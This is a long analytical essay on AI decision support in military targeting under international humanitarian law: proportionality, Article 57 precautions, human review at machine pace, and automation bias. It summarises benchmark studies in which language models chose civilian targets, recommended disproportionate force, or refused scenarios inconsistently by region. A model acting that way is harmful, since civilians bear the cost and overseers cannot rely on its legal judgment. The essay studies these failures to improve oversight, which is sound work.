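This supports Dorsey's claim about the order in which attackers should work. She treats proportionality as a last safeguard, which applies once an attacker has taken every feasible precaution and still expects to harm civilians. An attacker who starts by asking whether eight deaths are acceptable may stop at "yes" and never learn that the number could have been three. Software that looks for less harmful options handles the first step, which is also the easiest to compute. When it can't reduce the expected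 deaths far enough, someone must still decide whether the attack is proportionate.

### Does the rule require a human decision?

Some lawyers argue that the law prescribes an analysis, regardless of whether a person or a machine carries it out. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, makes this argument about autonomous weapons. If the argument holds for those weapons, it should apply even more strongly to decision-support systems, where a person still gives the order.

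Jensen begins with Article 57, which lists an attacker's duties but does not separately require human judgment, and states have not agreed to add that requirement. Germany and Greece read the law as requiring some human control, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Jensen also argues that people would still be accountable if machines were used. He thinks "those who plan or decide" includes the commanders who send a system into battle, and he extends responsibility to the people who develop, review and approve it. He concludes that the law should require the "best application possible" of its rules, even if a machine provides it.

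Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen cites, goes further and argues that the reasonable commander standard is a product of history that lawyers could adapt to machines. Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that invokes the principles of humanity, but Kurosaki argues that the clause counts in favour of machines if they would spare more civilians.

Military practice gives this position some support. Merel Ekelhof, another scholar Jensen discusses, describes an F-16 pilot who cannot see the target because of bad weather. The pilot relies on a briefing, on a targeting cell that included a lawyer, and on computers that time the release and guide the bomb. Nobody in this chain sees and weighs everything, as the lone commander of legal theory does. A family living above the drone workshop also has more reason to care whether someone stops an unlawful strike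 than whether a human judged its proportionality.

Jensen accepts that technology in 2020 lacked humanlike judgment, and he does not claim that any existing system could apply the proportionality rule. He also accepts that a state may not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the rule. His argument also depends on being able to tell which application of the rule is best. Lawyers could check a machine's answer against the correct one in clear cases, such as a bomb that would kill 50 civilians and one guard, but the workshop case has no agreed answer.

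Taylor Woodcock, a researcher at the Asser Institute, reaches the opposite conclusion. According to the institute's summary of her article (Asser Institute, 2023), proportionality requires judgments that depend on context, are qualitative as well as quantitative, and place a value on human life. Machine learning finds correlations in earlier data, while a commander must work out which facts matter in this case and why. Woodcock therefore considers software unfit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate. She is also wary of software that only supplies information, because its errors and biases can shape the commander's reasoning. She rejects the question of whether machines would "comply better" than people because it assumes that the law is concerned only with results, whereas she thinks the rule also protects civilians by requiring a certain quality of decision.

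Part of this objection has weakened since 2023. A language model can read a description of a particular strike and discuss which facts matter. Older systems that compared a few measurements with past data could not do this. Commanders also learn what is reasonable from earlier cases. But discussing the facts fluently doesn't provide authority for the value the model places on eight lives, and its users may not know where that value came from.

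Anna Rosalie Greipl, writing in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), disagrees with lawyers' tendency to imagine an ideal decision-maker who is rational, free of emotion and in control of the technology. A machine can look better than a person by that standard. Greipl objects to it partly because software contains its developers' assumptions. For example, a system that looks for threatening movements may flag a civilian who walks differently because of a disability.

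The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025) argues that people need emotion for flexible moral reasoning, and would limit AI to assisting human decisions. But emotion can help or harm that reasoning. A commander who dreads killing children may search harder for another option, while one who wants revenge may not search at all. Greipl suggests a use for AI that takes account of both effects, which is to help people notice and manage their emotions while leaving the decision to them.

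Dorsey worries most about how working with numbers for a long time changes people. During the Vietnam War, the United States scored villages on how far the government controlled them, using data that officials sometimes manipulated and that missed much of what was happening. She sees AI decision support as the latest stage in a habit of favouring what is easy to measure. Casualty cut-off values are part of this history, because a number meant only to decide who approves a strike can come to seem like an acceptable toll. She fears that software will strengthen the habit until commanders see civilian deaths as routine and lose practice in judging them.

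Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, doubt that judging proportionality was ever so free of calculation. They describe legal commentaries on proportionality as an "analogue" form of decision support that guided commanders before software did. In their account, proportionality once left room for discretion within particular rules, but has become a "master norm" through which lawyers can accept new technologies as lawful. They argue that AI fits this way of thinking unusually well, since both rely on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to turn the world into data.

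This criticism applies to the law as much as to the software. If Gunneflo and Noll are right, restricting AI will not be enough to restore the kind of judgment Dorsey wants, because the legal test itself encourages commanders to count. Their comparison is limited, though, because software can give an answer for a named building at a particular hour. That answer is much easier to adopt without thinking than a commentary's guidance on how to think about any strike, which the reader still has to apply.

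Jensen, Woodcock and Dorsey all hold people responsible for complying with the law. A hypothetical test shows where they differ. Suppose experienced commanders and lawyers assess 200 past strikes, and a program then matches the majority's answers more often than individual officers do. Jensen could treat this as good evidence that a military may rely on the program. Woodcock would presumably still object, because predicting a panel's verdict is different from judging the value of the lives at stake. Dorsey would want to know whether officers who used the program still looked for less harmful options. The dispute is therefore partly about facts, such as how software affects its users, and partly about whether the rule has any purpose beyond producing right answers.

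The treaty's wording favours a position between Jensen's and Woodcock's on decision-support systems. The treaty binds "those who plan or decide" and does not forbid them to consider a calculation. But an officer who approves the workshop strike should be able to explain why eight deaths are not excessive. Saying that the software rated the strike proportionate does not explain this, because it leaves out the drones and the advance. The officer would learn more from the estimated harm, the expected effect on the enemy, the safer alternatives, and the assumptions that could change the result than from a label of "proportionate".

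### Language models as planners

Researchers have begun to test how language models, the technology behind chatbots, choose targets. This matters in practice because militaries are already trying out such models for planning. In March 2025 the Pentagon engaged Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril for Thunderforge, a project that uses language models to draft operational plans and test them in simulated war games.

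Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Drinkall set 30 simulations each in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional nations for 14 turns. Each nation could choose up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen were actions such as diplomacy, messages and cyber operations. The other 15 were air strikes, with five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

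He measured legal risk by counting strikes on civilian targets, which conflict with the principle of distinction, and strikes on dual-use targets, which may be lawful but need careful assessment. He measured moral risk by giving each type of dual-use or civilian target a harm score based on average civilian deaths in three real attacks. The scores ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, with a railway station at 30 and a hospital at 210.

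| Model | Civilian-target strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average harm score, first four turns | Average harm score, last five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | About two-thirds | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | About a third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | About a sixth | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

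Every model chose some civilian targets, and the harm scores rose as the crises went on. LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only two models whose numbers of civilian strikes differed by a statistically reliable amount. The models did not differ reliably in how often they struck dual-use targets. The region made little difference to the number of civilian strikes. Drinkall concludes that a military choosing between models is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

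Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns can take 252 actions, so LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes made up about 1.4% of the possible total and Gemini-2.5's about 0.4%. A human staff that proposed bombing hospitals or refugee camps at either rate would still be alarming. But Drinkall did not test human players, and he acknowledges that offering a menu of actions in which half were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The models also acted as governments whose choices took effect at once, whereas a decision-support system makes suggestions that an officer can reject.

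The main limitation of Drinkall's simulation as a test of proportionality is that it did not let the models weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Drinkall gave targets no score for military advantage. He fixed the harm from each type of strike and did not count civilians who might die near a military airbase. His results show which kinds of target the models picked, but they provide little evidence of whether the models could judge if eight deaths were too many to justify striking a drone workshop.

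In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed that question more directly. In January and February 2026 they gave nine models 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, with names removed, and asked for a course of action. Three experts in military law had turned the legal principles into checklists. The proportionality checklist drew on past cases to compare expected advantage with expected harm. Three language models then marked the answers by majority vote.

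| Models | Legal constraints mentioned | Legal constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Three large open models | 70.1–78.3% | 75.6–82.2% | 2.9–5.1% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 25.4–30.2% | 31.0–38.5% | 0.7–1.5% |

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total, ahead of attacks on protected sites at 27%. The small models often recommended striking hospitals or civilian areas without noting that these were protected. The three leading commercial models mostly made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several competing aims. Since models that mentioned more of the constraints also respected more of them, Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to notice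 the legal problem. If so, listing the protected sites in the prompt and asking about civilian harm might prevent many violations.

The models' refusals did not reliably reflect legal judgment. The commercial models all refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, yet no model refused one from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable. Compression was a bigger problem. When Li and colleagues shrank the smallest Llama model to run faster on limited hardware, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. A military that tests only the full-sized model before deploying a compressed copy would not know how the copy behaves.

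The commercial models' seemingly respectable scores are hard to interpret. The three models that marked the answers were also among the nine tested, and Li and colleagues did not report how human officers would score. A checklist also works best where lawyers already agree. Either decision might be reasonable in the workshop case, but a checklist that allows only "compliant" or "violation" must mark one of them wrong. Even a model that scored 92% would breach about 80 of every 1,000 legal constraints it faced.

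Developers have released stronger models since both tests, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models performed. Comparable published tests of the later models are hard to find. A better test of proportionality would have many commanders and the software assess the same strikes, then check whether the software's answers fell within the range of the commanders' answers. It should also check whether the answers stayed the same when someone changed a detail that ought not to matter, such as the nationality of the civilians.

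### One threshold, thousands of strikes

The workshop example considers one strike on its own, but a military that uses software to find targets may carry out hundreds a day. The law allows some strikes to be assessed together. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that military advantage means the advantage of "the attack considered as a whole", and the Lieber Institute essay treats this as customary law. If an attack consists of several strikes, the harm from all of them also counts. But the essay finds no basis in present law for adding up the harm from separate attacks, or from a whole campaign, and comparing the total with the campaign's strategic advantage. The remark in the Kupreškić judgment about repeated attacks supports counting their combined harm, though the judges did not need it for their decision.

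The Rome Statute, under which the International Criminal Court tries war crimes, refers to the "overall" military advantage. It also sets a higher standard for conviction, requiring that the harm be "clearly" excessive and that the attacker knew it would be.

Proportionality therefore depends heavily on what counts as one attack. Suppose the enemy has ten equal drone workshops but only enough parts to keep six of them busy. Destroying any one achieves almost nothing because the others can take over its work, but destroying all ten stops production. If each strike is a separate attack, the first few could hardly justify any civilian deaths. If the ten strikes form one attack, the military advantage is large, but the attacker must weigh it against the civilian deaths at all ten sites.

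A badly designed system could mix the two methods, crediting each strike with the value of ending drone production while counting only the deaths at that strike's address. Almost any strike would then appear proportionate, and the system would count the same advantage ten times. To prevent this, the attacker has to define the attack before assessing it and use that definition for both harm and advantage.

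Software also changes what happens when reasonable people disagree. Imagine 1,000 separate strikes like the one on the workshop, each with eight expected deaths. Half of the officers deciding on them would accept up to 12 deaths, and the other half up to six.

| Who decides | Strikes approved | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, each using their own limit | 500 | 4,000 |
| Officers who all follow software with a limit of 12 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
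| Officers who all follow software with a limit of six | 0 | 0 |

If both limits are reasonable, a lawyer who examines the strikes one at a time may find nothing unlawful in any of them. Yet choosing one limit over the other changes the death toll by 8,000. When officers decide separately, the cautious ones offset the permissive ones, but whoever sets a single limit for everyone settles a disputed moral question for the whole campaign before seeing the facts of any strike.

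A common limit also has advantages. It gives civilians in one district the same protection as those in the next, and it can restrain an officer who would have accepted 50 deaths. Auditors can find it, question it and change it everywhere at once, which they cannot do with the private standards of several hundred officers. Because the limit applies so widely, the choice of limit has larger consequences, good or bad.

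The proportionality rule applies to each attack, so it is poorly suited to controlling that choice. The duty of constant care is better suited because it covers military operations in general. It could reasonably require a military to justify the limit before using it, keep a running total of expected deaths, and compare that total with the deaths investigators find. Dorsey likewise argues that attackers should take the actual harm from earlier strikes into account in later decisions.

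The military would also need to update its estimates of advantage. After 100 strikes on workshops, the enemy may have begun to import complete drones, so destroying another workshop would achieve very little. If the database still lists a workshop as worth 60 drones, the software will keep recommending strikes that are expected to kill as many civilians as the earlier ones.

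## How much human review does the law require when recommendations come at machine speed?

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran during the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that this was ten times what the military could manage before it had Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

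In a sworn court filing in June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated that US forces had sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" within 96 hours, with help from Grok, a language model made by Elon Musk's xAI. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that he did not explain how operators had used Grok. The government was trying to end a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so Stanley had a reason to stress how much the military relies on Grok. But his count agrees with Cooper's announcement in March of nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours, which the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported.

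At 1,000 targets a day, there is one every 86 seconds on average. If 20 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. Central Command counted just over 1,250 targets after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, so the pace fell to about 250 on the second day.

| Period | Targets (approximate) | One target every | Time per target for each of 20 teams |
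|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Second 24 hours | 250 | 5 minutes 46 seconds | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| First 96 hours, on average | 2,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 58 minutes |

Extra teams do not help with a step that only one person may perform. If the same commander had to sign every file on the first day, that commander had 86 seconds for each, however many analysts had worked on it. Cooper said humans would always make the final decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). To judge the quality of those decisions, we would need to know how many people were making them.

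Staff may have done most of the work before the war, so the pace doesn't prove that the review was careless. Israeli targeting teams spent many months building their list for Iran, according to Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*. If 20 teams prepare 1,000 targets over 100 eight-hour working days, they have 16 hours for each. American strikes fell sharply on the second day, which would fit a force working through a prepared list, though the fall may only reflect how many aircraft and missiles were ready for the opening attack.

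Information about prepared targets goes out of date, however, so someone has to recheck it shortly before the attack. Defense officials quoted in Newser's *Outdated data may be behind US strike on school* feared that strikes could be too fast and numerous for analysts to keep information current. According to a report carried by KEYT, CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence for "expediency" before strikes that included the one on the school in Minab.

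Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Global Security Review answers this kind of criticism by saying that analysts still verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. This answer describes the steps but not how long anyone spends on them. The dispute depends on facts that the military holds: how many people worked at each step, when someone last checked each target against fresh information, and how many proposals they rejected.

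### Urgency of the attacker's own making

Article 57 sets no minimum number of minutes for review, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. A crew watching a launcher raise a missile may have one minute, and a one-minute check may then satisfy the law. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the early days of the war, so finding launchers was urgent. There is usually time for a longer check of a barracks that has been listed in the database for ten years, because it will probably still be there the next day.

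No tribunal appears to have ruled on whether an attacker can rely on a shortage of time that it created itself, by choosing the date, the number of targets and the size of its staff. The attacker's best argument is that attacking quickly has military value. Destroying air defences all at once protects the aircraft that follow, and surprise catches people and equipment before they scatter. The Israeli military said it had looked for a moment when senior Iranian officials would meet, according to Iran International's *Israel says months of planning led to surprise Iran strikes* (2026). The states' own definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, so a court could not ignore these advantages.

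But if tempo counted without limit, an army could excuse thinner checks by adopting a faster schedule. Wolf's reading of "feasible" has the same weakness. The law does not require a fast schedule. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that it permits attacks on enemy forces but does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target. A commander who delays a lawful strike by a day for more checking may lose an advantage but breaks no rule of targeting law.

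The most workable solution is to judge what was feasible when someone chose the tempo, as well as what was feasible at the time of the strike. Article 57 binds those who plan attacks, and the duty of constant care covers military operations as a whole, which plausibly includes scheduling and staffing them. Suppose a proper review of a fixed site takes one team two hours, so twenty teams can review 240 sites a day. Planners who want to strike 1,000 sites on the first day can start reviewing about four days earlier, bring in 84 teams, or strike fewer sites. If any of these options was practicable, "there was no time" is a weak defence for the planners. The officer on the night shift, who had 29 minutes and used them well, may still have done everything feasible.

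The Mekele award supports this distinction. It excused Eritrea's use of inexperienced crews because Eritrea had hardly any others. A military that spent months preparing and chose when to begin would find it harder to claim that it could not get more reviewers.

Surprise also justifies haste only for targets that would move, hide or shoot back once the war began. Software that already ranks targets could mark these and leave the rest for slower review. The case for haste weakens further as enemy fire declines. By 10 March, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and missile attacks by 90%. Yet American forces had still averaged about 500 targets a day since the fourth day of the war, and their total passed 5,500 on 11 March. Some of those strikes may have been urgent attacks on the remaining launchers, but enemy fire alone does not explain why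 the pace held steady.

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University, see a danger even if every target is lawful. Armies used to leave many lawful targets alone partly because they could not find them all. In their example, a system that generates 50 targets a day replaces analysts who identified 100 a year. They suggest presuming that software-assisted strikes are unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allowing such strikes to harm civilians only when the target is of high value. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by hiding among more civilians. He also doesn't know whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

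### When new information should stop a strike

An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" before the weapon lands that the approved target is civilian. A program may hold this information without anyone noticing it, so the duty has little practical effect unless the program passes the information to someone who can stop the strike.

The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed in Iran were alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An alert about old data does not make it apparent that a building is civilian, since an old record may still be right. On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel therefore does not apply. But the commander does know from the alert that nobody has verified the target recently, and the duty to do everything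 feasible to verify it still applies. If the target is a fixed building and a check would take an hour, the commander should suspend the strike for that hour. If the target is a missile about to launch, the commander may have good reason to go ahead without the check.

Software also lets one mistake affect many targets. Suppose an officer finds that a depot on the target list is now a clinic, and traces the error to a database field that nobody has updated since 2016. Forty other targets depend on the same field. It is not apparent that any particular one is civilian, so the duty to cancel may not cover them. The duty of constant care is a better basis for suspending all forty until someone has checked them. A database search could identify them in seconds, so it would be hard to argue that this precaution was not feasible.

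A stop order must also travel as fast as the order to strike. An analyst who doubts a target an hour before the attack should be able to halt it without going through five offices. A military can rehearse halting an attack and measure how long it takes.

If half the targets on a list carry a warning, busy officers will learn to dismiss them. The system should rank warnings by the danger to civilians, and anyone who overrides a serious one should have to enter their name and a reason.

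### Do people defer to the machine?

A reviewer with the time and power to stop a strike must also be willing to disagree with the software. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) observes that people often treat errors in decision-support systems as non-critical because they assume human oversight will correct them. Several experiments have tested whether people do correct such errors.

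*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could then change their answer after receiving advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The advice was randomly right or wrong, so switching was sometimes the correct choice. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. The survey dates from 2022, before chatbots became common.

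*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

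By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, roughly the number expected if every easy round with AI advice counted, including those in which a cadet was already right and kept the answer. But distrust can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

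An Israeli study came closer to real targeting. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

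These results are evidence against the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but they don't show that review works. An officer could trust a program less than an analyst, approving 70% of the program's bad proposals and 80% of the analyst's, and still let through most of the program's errors.

Conditions in the experiments were also easier than those in war. In the aircraft tests, people formed their own opinion before they saw any advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target usually sees the proposal first. None of the three experiments reproduced a 12-hour shift with hundreds of files from a system that is nearly always right. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, Romeo and Conti (2025) note earlier findings that overload and time pressure make people rely more on automation. High accuracy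 has the same effect, because users who rarely see an error stop looking for one.

Study results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work similar to their own. Trained officers with enough time may therefore defer to software less than critics fear, but nobody has published a test of officers working at the pace of the first day in Iran.

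Kahn and colleagues also think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds for each decision were probably wrong. They attribute the outcomes instead to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. If they are right, better reviewers would have helped less than a stricter confidence threshold.

### Which remedies work?

Explaining recommendations is the most popular remedy, but the results are mixed. In the second Israeli experiment, the researchers gave participants more detail about the intelligence, and the gap between trust in people and trust in software disappeared. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the added detail was three points of source data. The researchers believe this detail led to more thoughtful judgments. But more trust helps only when the recommendation is right. Romeo and Conti found that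 explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced users.

There is better evidence for making people check for themselves. Romeo and Conti report that users who put more effort into verifying recommendations accept fewer wrong ones. In targeting, an officer might have to record what a recent image shows before the system reveals its score. This takes time, so it conflicts with a tempo that leaves each team a few minutes.

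Telling users how thoroughly developers have tested a system also changes their behaviour. The West Point cadets switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the difference came from the cadets' trust in the label. That trust serves them well only if the military labels its systems honestly.

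Training may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but the experiment did not test this. The cadets had more technical education and scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, and the two surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but other differences between cadets and civilian students remain. A military could find out fairly cheaply by randomly assigning officers to a course on automation bias and then testing everyone on a mix of good and bad recommendations.

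### Can speed protect civilians?

Faster software could plausibly make attacks safer for civilians by giving analysts more time to examine each target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that is 18 minutes of analysis. If software cut the collecting to one hour, an analyst could spend the other nine examining a single difficult target. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a similar hope, that "in a perfect world" people would have more time for matters such as complying with the law.

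Speed can also shorten the gap between verification and attack. A building that someone checked an hour ago is much less likely to have changed its use than one checked last year. If a camera then shows a school bus at the gate, a fast system can warn the pilot in time to call off the attack.

Whether civilians benefit depends on what the military does with the time it saves. If collecting takes an hour and analysis still takes 18 minutes, Cukor's analyst could instead process seven targets in a shift, giving none of them more thought than before. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, since people still validate the labels AI attaches to objects, but the clearest gains it reports are in volume and staffing. If 20 people now do the work of 2,000, each target gets one-hundredth of the human working time. Much of the time saved had gone on chores, but a military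 that wants credit for protecting civilians should be able to show that it used some of that time for more rigorous checks.

The software must also be accurate in the conditions where the military uses it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, and only 30% of the time in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts. Later versions are surely better, but the result in snow shows why an average score from one setting is a poor reason to shorten the review in another.

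Finally, someone has to separate the hard cases from the easy ones. A US Senate bill from Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for extra human review. This would help with blurred images and conflicting reports, but not when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong output. For example, a school may look like an easy case because it has a fixed location and an old record clearly labels it as part of a military base. Reviewers therefore need to examine a random sample of the easy cases as thoroughly as the hard ones.

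### What a real review needs

Gillibrand's bill is one of several that US senators introduced in May and June 2026 to regulate military AI. Most would require a human to keep authority over the use of force but, as Just Security observes, they do not settle how much time, information and independence that person needs. Article 57 gives no figures either, but its duties imply some minimum conditions.

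A reviewer needs enough time to make the checks that each target requires. Checking a launcher in the desert may take a few minutes, while checking a building in a town may take several hours. When proposals arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the military should postpone action on the targets that can wait. If it instead shortens every review to clear the queue, the software's pace in effect determines how carefully people check its proposals.

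The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the system being reviewed, or the check will be circular. A letter to the defense secretary, published by Senator Kaine's office, says that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated" as a target although an analyst had reportedly raised doubts as early as 2019.

A reviewer who doubts a target must be able to stop the strike, which the officer who had doubts about the Belgrade target could not do. Reviewers should not have to prove that a target is civilian to refuse it, because the presumption of civilian status puts the burden of proof on those who want to attack. Superiors also should not judge reviewers by how many targets they approve.

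The military should record every refusal, with the reason and what happened next. The number of refusals means little by itself. If officers refuse five of 1,000 proposals, the software may be excellent or the officers may not be checking its proposals. An independent audit of a random sample can help tell which. If auditors estimate that about five of the 1,000 were wrong, the officers may have caught nearly all of them, but if the estimate is 100, the officers approved at least 95 wrong proposals. Auditors can also insert proposals they know to be wrong into a training exercise run at the pace of a real campaign, and count how many the reviewers stop.

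## When does the law require using an AI system, and when does it forbid it?

No treaty requires or forbids armed forces to use AI to find or check targets. But they must do everything feasible to verify each target, and Wolf treats the choice of method as part of that duty. An exercise that counts how many wrong proposals get past reviewers can also help a military decide whether to use the software at all.

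Suppose a headquarters has to check 1,000 buildings. Analysts working alone would wrongly clear 60 civilian buildings for attack, but only 20 if they also used software that compares each building with recent images. If the headquarters already has the software and the check takes minutes, it would struggle to show that it did everything feasible if it left the software off. If using the software instead raised the number of errors from 20 to 60, the same duty would count against using it, even if the slower method meant striking fewer targets. Under Wolf's weighing test, a large enough military disadvantage could change either answer.

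The case for a duty to use AI is much stronger for checking targets than for finding them. Comparing an approved target with a fresh image or a list of hospitals helps to verify it, whereas a program that proposes new targets adds to the number that someone has to verify. An army that doesn't use such a program may miss lawful targets, but it breaks no duty of precaution, because the law doesn't require it to attack every lawful target. A government that defends a target generator by saying that the law requires the best technology would therefore also have to show that the generator's proposals, after review, include fewer civilians than the targets it would otherwise have attacked.

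Often nobody knows the software's error rate. The cautious answer is to keep the slower method until someone has tested the new one. This favours one unmeasured method over another, since militaries have rarely measured their analysts' errors either. But misplaced trust in a program can do more damage, because a flaw in it can recur in every similar file, while an analyst's mistake usually affects only one.

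A military can avoid guesswork by running the software alongside its analysts. For a few weeks, both assess the same cases, nobody acts on the software's output, and investigators establish the truth for a sample of the cases. A force that had time for such a trial but skipped it would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible.

### The older dispute over guided bombs

Lawyers had a similar argument about precision-guided weapons. Fewer than one in ten of the bombs and missiles the American-led coalition used from the air in the 1991 Gulf War were guided, compared with about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. As guided weapons spread, some lawyers argued that customary law now required their use in towns. The American lawyer Stuart Belt made that case in 2000, after the Kosovo campaign.

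Under the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, attackers have no general duty to use guided weapons, but they may sometimes be unable to meet their other obligations without them. An unguided bomb dropped on tanks in an empty desert endangers no civilians. If the tanks are parked beside a clinic and the attacker has a guided bomb to spare, choosing the unguided one would probably breach the duty to minimise incidental harm. An attacker with no guided bombs must look for another tactic, and must not attack if the expected harm is excessive.

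A conditional duty of this kind holds well-equipped forces to a stricter standard than poorly equipped ones. Some critics considered this unfair, but the feasibility requirement already has the same effect. The Mekele award, for example, made allowance for Eritrea's inexperienced crews. For the same reason, Article 57 probably does not oblige a state to buy or build targeting software it lacks. But once the software is in service, the state can no longer say that the precaution was unavailable.

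The comparison with guided bombs is imperfect. A commander might save a guided bomb today for a more difficult target tomorrow. This excuse is weaker for software because running a program does not use it up, although analysts have limited time to check its output. Accuracy is also easier to establish for bombs. Engineers can drop them on a test range, measure how far they miss, and expect roughly similar results in war, but a program that recognises fighters in one city may fail in the next because people there live differently.

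Precision guidance also reduces harm only around a target that someone has already chosen. The bombs that struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade were satellite-guided and landed where the planners had sent them. Commanders with better weapons may also be tempted to attack in places where they would once have held fire. If an army halves its error rate but triples its number of strikes, it will attack 50 percent more civilians by mistake than before.

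### What a military needs to know first

Finding out which method verifies targets better requires testing both on the same task. Just Security's early figures for Maven are a rare public comparison: the system correctly identified 60% of tanks, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy has mattered in practice since at least 2019, when the American military used it in the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Those test results are now out of date, so a commander deciding whether to rely on Maven in 2026 would need figures for the current version.

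The early figures also omit much that a lawyer would want to know. They seem to measure how many real tanks the system recognised. A system that misses four tanks in ten is poor at finding targets, but the missed tanks do not endanger civilians. For verification, how often the system mistakes a bus or a tractor for a tank matters more. The comparison also lacks a score for analysts in snow, so it doesn't show how much of Maven's drop to 30% there came from the software and how much from bad pictures.

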